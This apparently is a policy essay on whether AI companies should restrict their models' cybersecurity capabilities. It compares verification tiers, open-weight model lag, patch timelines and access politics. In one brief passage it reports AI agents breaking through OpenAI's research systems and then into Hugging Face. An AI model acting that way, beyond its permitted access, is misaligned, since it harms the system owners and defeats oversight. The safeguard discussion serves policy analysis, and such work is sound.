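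A week later, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Vetted organisations got Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that detect risky requests, including some about cybersecurity, and pass them to a weaker model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that these activate in less than 5% of sessions. That figure doesn't show how often they hinder defenders, because most sessions don't involve security. If 2% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers activated in all of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

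Companies also monitor what users do. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Security professionals can apply to have fewer of their requests refused if they prove who they are and what they do. In October Anthropic divided this access into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

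| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Testing power grids and flight systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

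OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier covers common defensive work, while Red covers advanced security tests and vulnerability research. Individuals can normally get only Blue. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval on top of Red. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

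Both companies can also ban users. A ban comes only after someone has misused the model, so it limits how much harm one account can do. Bans should work better when the account belongs to a registered business or a person who has shown a passport, because an identity is harder to replace than an email address.

The newest type of safeguard gives users a model's results without letting them use the model directly. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches. Customers receive the findings but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This looks like a good compromise for companies that want to repair their own software, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs to test an unusual idea.

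### How long restriction lasts

None of these controls works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The main measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

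The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 short security tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI also simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards this result as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations.

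Open-weight models may be catching up faster in security than in other fields. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, but the model was five months behind on AISI's short security tasks. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months in security and six overall.

But Opus 4.6 came before the big improvement in exploit writing, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview as quickly. A July test of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, suggests that open-weight models may take longer. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 failed to use any of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to run its own code, while the most capable models succeeded on 20 on average. The testers had switched off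 the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

Kimi K3's weights were due for release almost four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so open-weight models lagged by longer than that on browser exploits. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. XBOW built its Chrome exploit chain with a public OpenAI model after only four months, but OpenAI can monitor the models it runs and ban users. It seems reasonable to guess that open-weight models will be able to do the same work six to twelve months after Mythos Preview, between October 2026 and April 2027.

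The table is based on the assumption that open-weight models catch up four or seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April. Most defenders have a shorter head start than that, because they didn't get access on the first day.

| Who got access to a Mythos model | Date | Head start with a four-month lag | Head start with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing members | 7 April | 4 months | 7 months |
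| The next 150 organisations | 2 June | 2 months | 5 months |
| Security teams joining the new tiers | 6 October | None | 1 month |

The table overstates the problem for defenders who used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations in its verified programme on 16 April, and AISI counts GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as that month's two big advances. Still, if an AI company takes half a year to vet defenders, they lose much of the advantage it was trying to give them.

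### Whether fixes arrive in time

Glasswing's results up to 22 May show how quickly finding flaws stopped being the hard part. Members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security experts checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

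Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Patches took two weeks on average, but that figure presumably covers only the flaws already patched. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

If maintainers released the 75 patches over the six weeks since Glasswing began, they were fixing about 50 serious flaws a month. At that rate they would need over two years to fix the remaining 1,282, or about five months if they worked five times as fast. More patches were probably on the way, since most reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches that maintainers released without a notice.

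Companies patched their own code much faster than open-source projects patched theirs. In Claude Security's first three weeks, its customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, because a company can change its own code, while an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer. The severity of the flaws the companies patched isn't public, so they may have been easier to fix.

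Users then have to install the patches. The next table assumes that defenders find a flaw on the first day and release a fix after 14 days, and that users install it at a constant pace. The installation times are Qualys's medians, except for browsers, where two days is an assumption. The last two columns show how many machines are still vulnerable when attackers get a comparable model.

| Product | Half the remaining machines install the fix every | Unpatched after 4 months | Unpatched after 7 months |
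|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers | 2 days | About 0% | About 0% |
| Laptops | 14 days | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Business software (Spring4Shell) | 49 days | 22% | 6% |
| Application servers (WebLogic) | 125 days | 56% | 34% |
| Network equipment (Cisco IOS XE) | 232 days | 73% | 56% |

A four-month lag is plenty for browsers but far too short for network equipment, even if its makers find and fix flaws quickly. By May, the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a firewall maker and one of Glasswing's first partners, contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Customers who install these patches late could have more known flaws on their firewalls than before.

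### Which tasks are worth restricting

The ranking below is a judgement based on the three conditions and the cost to defenders.

| Task | Who gains most on the attacking side | What open-weight models could do by summer 2026 | Cost of refusals to defenders | Value of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building chains against hardened products | Small spyware firms and poorer governments | Nothing close to a full browser chain in tests | Low, except for independent researchers | High |
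| Running attacks at scale | Criminals with few staff | Attack weakly defended networks | Very low | Medium |
| Turning patches into exploits | Criminals who relied on old exploits | Exploit ordinary business software | Medium | Low to medium |
| Finding flaws in open code | Almost any attacker | Find many of the easier flaws | High | Low |

#### Building chains against hardened products

Exploit chains for browsers and phones meet all three conditions. Their cost kept smaller spyware firms and poorer governments out of the market, Kimi K3 couldn't do the hardest part of the work, and browser makers can get fixes to users well within the lag.

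Few defenders need a complete exploit chain. Browser makers and professional testing firms do, to learn whether their protections work, and they can apply for verified access. Independent researchers applying as individuals can get only Anthropic's Defense tier, which covers confirming a flaw but not developing exploits. A lone bug hunter like the one who earned $250,000 for a way out of Chrome's sandbox would now have to join a firm or use a less helpful model. If the safeguard discourages such people, Google could receive fewer of the bug reports it finds hardest to get.

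Vetting also has limits, as Peter Williams showed when he sold Trenchant's exploit components to a Russian broker. Caps of 75 and 25 users mean an AI company has to trust fewer people, but some of them may still be untrustworthy.

#### Running attacks at scale

Defenders rarely need to break into hundreds of unrelated organisations, so AI companies can block such attempts with very little effect on legitimate users. These attempts are also easier to recognise than bug-finding, because one account is attacking many targets. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data even in its highest tier.

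Attackers can avoid safeguards by using other models. The operator of the PaperCut campaign used an open-weight model, so no AI company could ban the account. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

One success in ten may be enough for a criminal. AISI estimates that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs $46. If Kimi K3 cost the same, each complete attack would cost about $460 on average, far less than a ransom. The simulation had no security staff, but a real network might have staff who notice the nine failures. Restricting the best models should therefore protect well-defended companies more than schools and small businesses. Murphy and Stone expect many schools and small businesses to invest in security only after an attack, so these won't use the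 delay that restrictions provide either.

#### Turning patches into exploits

Speed matters most here, and the best models are fast. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. But the PaperCut operator managed without the best models. Restricting them can't delay attacks much if one attacker can write the exploit with another tool and sell it to the rest.

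Safeguards that delay an attack help little unless the delay is long. If half the remaining machines install a fix every 30 days, the exposure formula gives an average exposure of 39 days when the first attack comes on day 5, 34 days when it comes on day 10, and 11 days when it comes on day 60. Safeguards might delay the first attack to day 60 for a difficult flaw in a browser or operating system, but probably not for one in a web application.

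Refusals also hinder defenders. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a working exploit is evidence that a flaw matters, which helps maintainers decide what to fix first. A security team may also want to use one to test whether a patch worked. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense access is acceptable for planned work, but too slow for a company that applies after a flaw becomes public and attackers are already using it.

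#### Finding flaws in open code

Anyone can read open-source code, and many public models can find flaws in it. A successful search can be cheap, as Xint's price of $4.24 for one serious Chrome flaw shows. Refusing requests to find flaws would mainly affect maintainers, students and companies checking the libraries they use, because a request looks much the same whether the person plans to fix the flaw or exploit it. Anthropic partly accepts this, since its public models will review code and patch known problems without requiring verification.

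Early access is still worth giving to maintainers. Mozilla had the staff and systems to fix the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, but a volunteer project with that many reports would gain little from early access without help fixing the flaws.

### The dispute over access

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman argues that defenders should get the best tools first, and that companies have to search their own systems before attackers get similar models, which he expects within months. He cites an incident in which AI agents broke through OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. He also asked a public OpenAI model to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour, though many probably weren't exploitable on their own. OpenAI sells the tools he recommends, but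 AISI's measurements support his point about timing.

Other people want stricter limits, especially on open-weight models. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argues that unless safety standards improve substantially, each new release is an uncontrolled experiment on the public. AISI points out that nobody can withdraw the copies once a model is released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, favouring openness where developers can manage the risks, along with investment in society's ability to cope with misuse. All of these proposals face the same difficulty, because the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Western rules alone would leave attackers with those models and give defenders fewer to choose from.

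The case for wide release is partly about who has power. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the real danger is that attackers and defenders have unequal capabilities and resources. Pesoli and colleagues add that defenders can't safely depend on a few companies to decide whether they can use a model, what it costs and whether they can inspect it. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack on its systems.

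The best evidence for this argument comes from June. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, apparently because of a reported weakness in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, and defenders lost their best tool overnight. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government later lifted the controls. Security teams still have good reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, and doing so doesn't give attackers anything they don't already have.

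There is still a case for safeguards on some new models. The argument that attackers will get the tools anyway is sound for ordinary web applications, where they already have them. It is much weaker for browser exploit chains, because a six-month delay helps defenders if browser makers use it to fix flaws. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that closed models' lead of about six months leaves time to warn people about AI takeover and prepare for it. Six months is long enough to prepare a browser for new hacking tools, but not most network equipment.

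The evidence best supports giving defenders early access to models, with strict limits on building exploit chains and carrying out mass attacks, but few limits on searching code for vulnerabilities. Those limits should loosen once open-weight models can do the same work, because the limits would then mainly hinder defenders.

### Who gets early access

Deciding who gets early access makes a few AI companies very influential. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms that get a model early can build products their competitors can't match. Selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both considering selling shares at the time, charge for their most powerful models without releasing them to the public.

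Commercial pressure may affect decisions about safety too. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a Mythos-level model, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5, saying the safeguards were now good enough. Anthropic had been testing them with outside experts for weeks, so the change may not have been sudden, but other outsiders had little time to judge it.

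Anthropic chose Glasswing's second group mainly by how much damage an attack on each member could do. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many users with few licences, and safer browsers and operating systems also benefit people who never use the model. But it favours large software makers, and a company that sells printer software to schools might not qualify. Many members of the first group were also the companies best able to find flaws without help.

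Access may also depend on location. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access. But Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government, so foreign infrastructure operators could hesitate to rely on it. For the middle tier, a small testing firm needs at least two certified testers and a year in business unless it has a recognised accreditation or a recent published finding, so a talented newcomer may have to wait.

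Another early complaint was that Glasswing members had to keep their findings confidential, but Anthropic later let them publish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Publishing matters because one company's discovery can reveal the same mistake in a competitor's product.

To reach smaller defenders, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in September, which it aims to use up within six months. Water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers are among those who get priority. They need the help more than Apple or Google does, but they have fewer people to act on what the models find. OpenAI's training programme for water systems and local governments may therefore matter more than the free use of its models.

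### Paying for repairs and automatic updates

Funding for AI access is large compared with the cost of repairs. Anthropic expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source projects. At $1,200 per fix, the figure from the earlier invented example, repairing them all would cost about $4.7 million. At ten times that cost per fix, the total would be $47 million, less than half of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing.

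Anthropic donated $4 million directly to open-source security groups. In August it added $35 million for securing open-source software, but in credits for using Claude. Credits can help people write patches, though they don't pay maintainers to review them. More money wouldn't immediately solve the problem either, because existing maintainers would have to teach new people the code. Still, a fix protects users even after attackers get around one model's refusals by switching to another model.

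Automatic updates have the same advantage. In the table of installation times, extending the lag from four months to seven lowers the share of vulnerable application servers from 56% to 34%. If those servers installed updates as quickly as laptops, the share after four months would be 0.5%. Three more months of restriction would therefore protect far fewer servers than faster updates, even if every AI company cooperated.

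Safeguards can start working on the day a model is released, while replacing firewalls and persuading hospitals to accept automatic updates takes years. For browser exploit chains, safeguards are worth having even without more spending on repairs, because vendors already fix flaws and deliver updates quickly. For edge devices and volunteer-run software libraries, most of the benefit depends on what people do with the extra months safeguards provide, so a government with a limited budget would probably do better to pay for maintainers and updates than to try to make the restrictions last longer.
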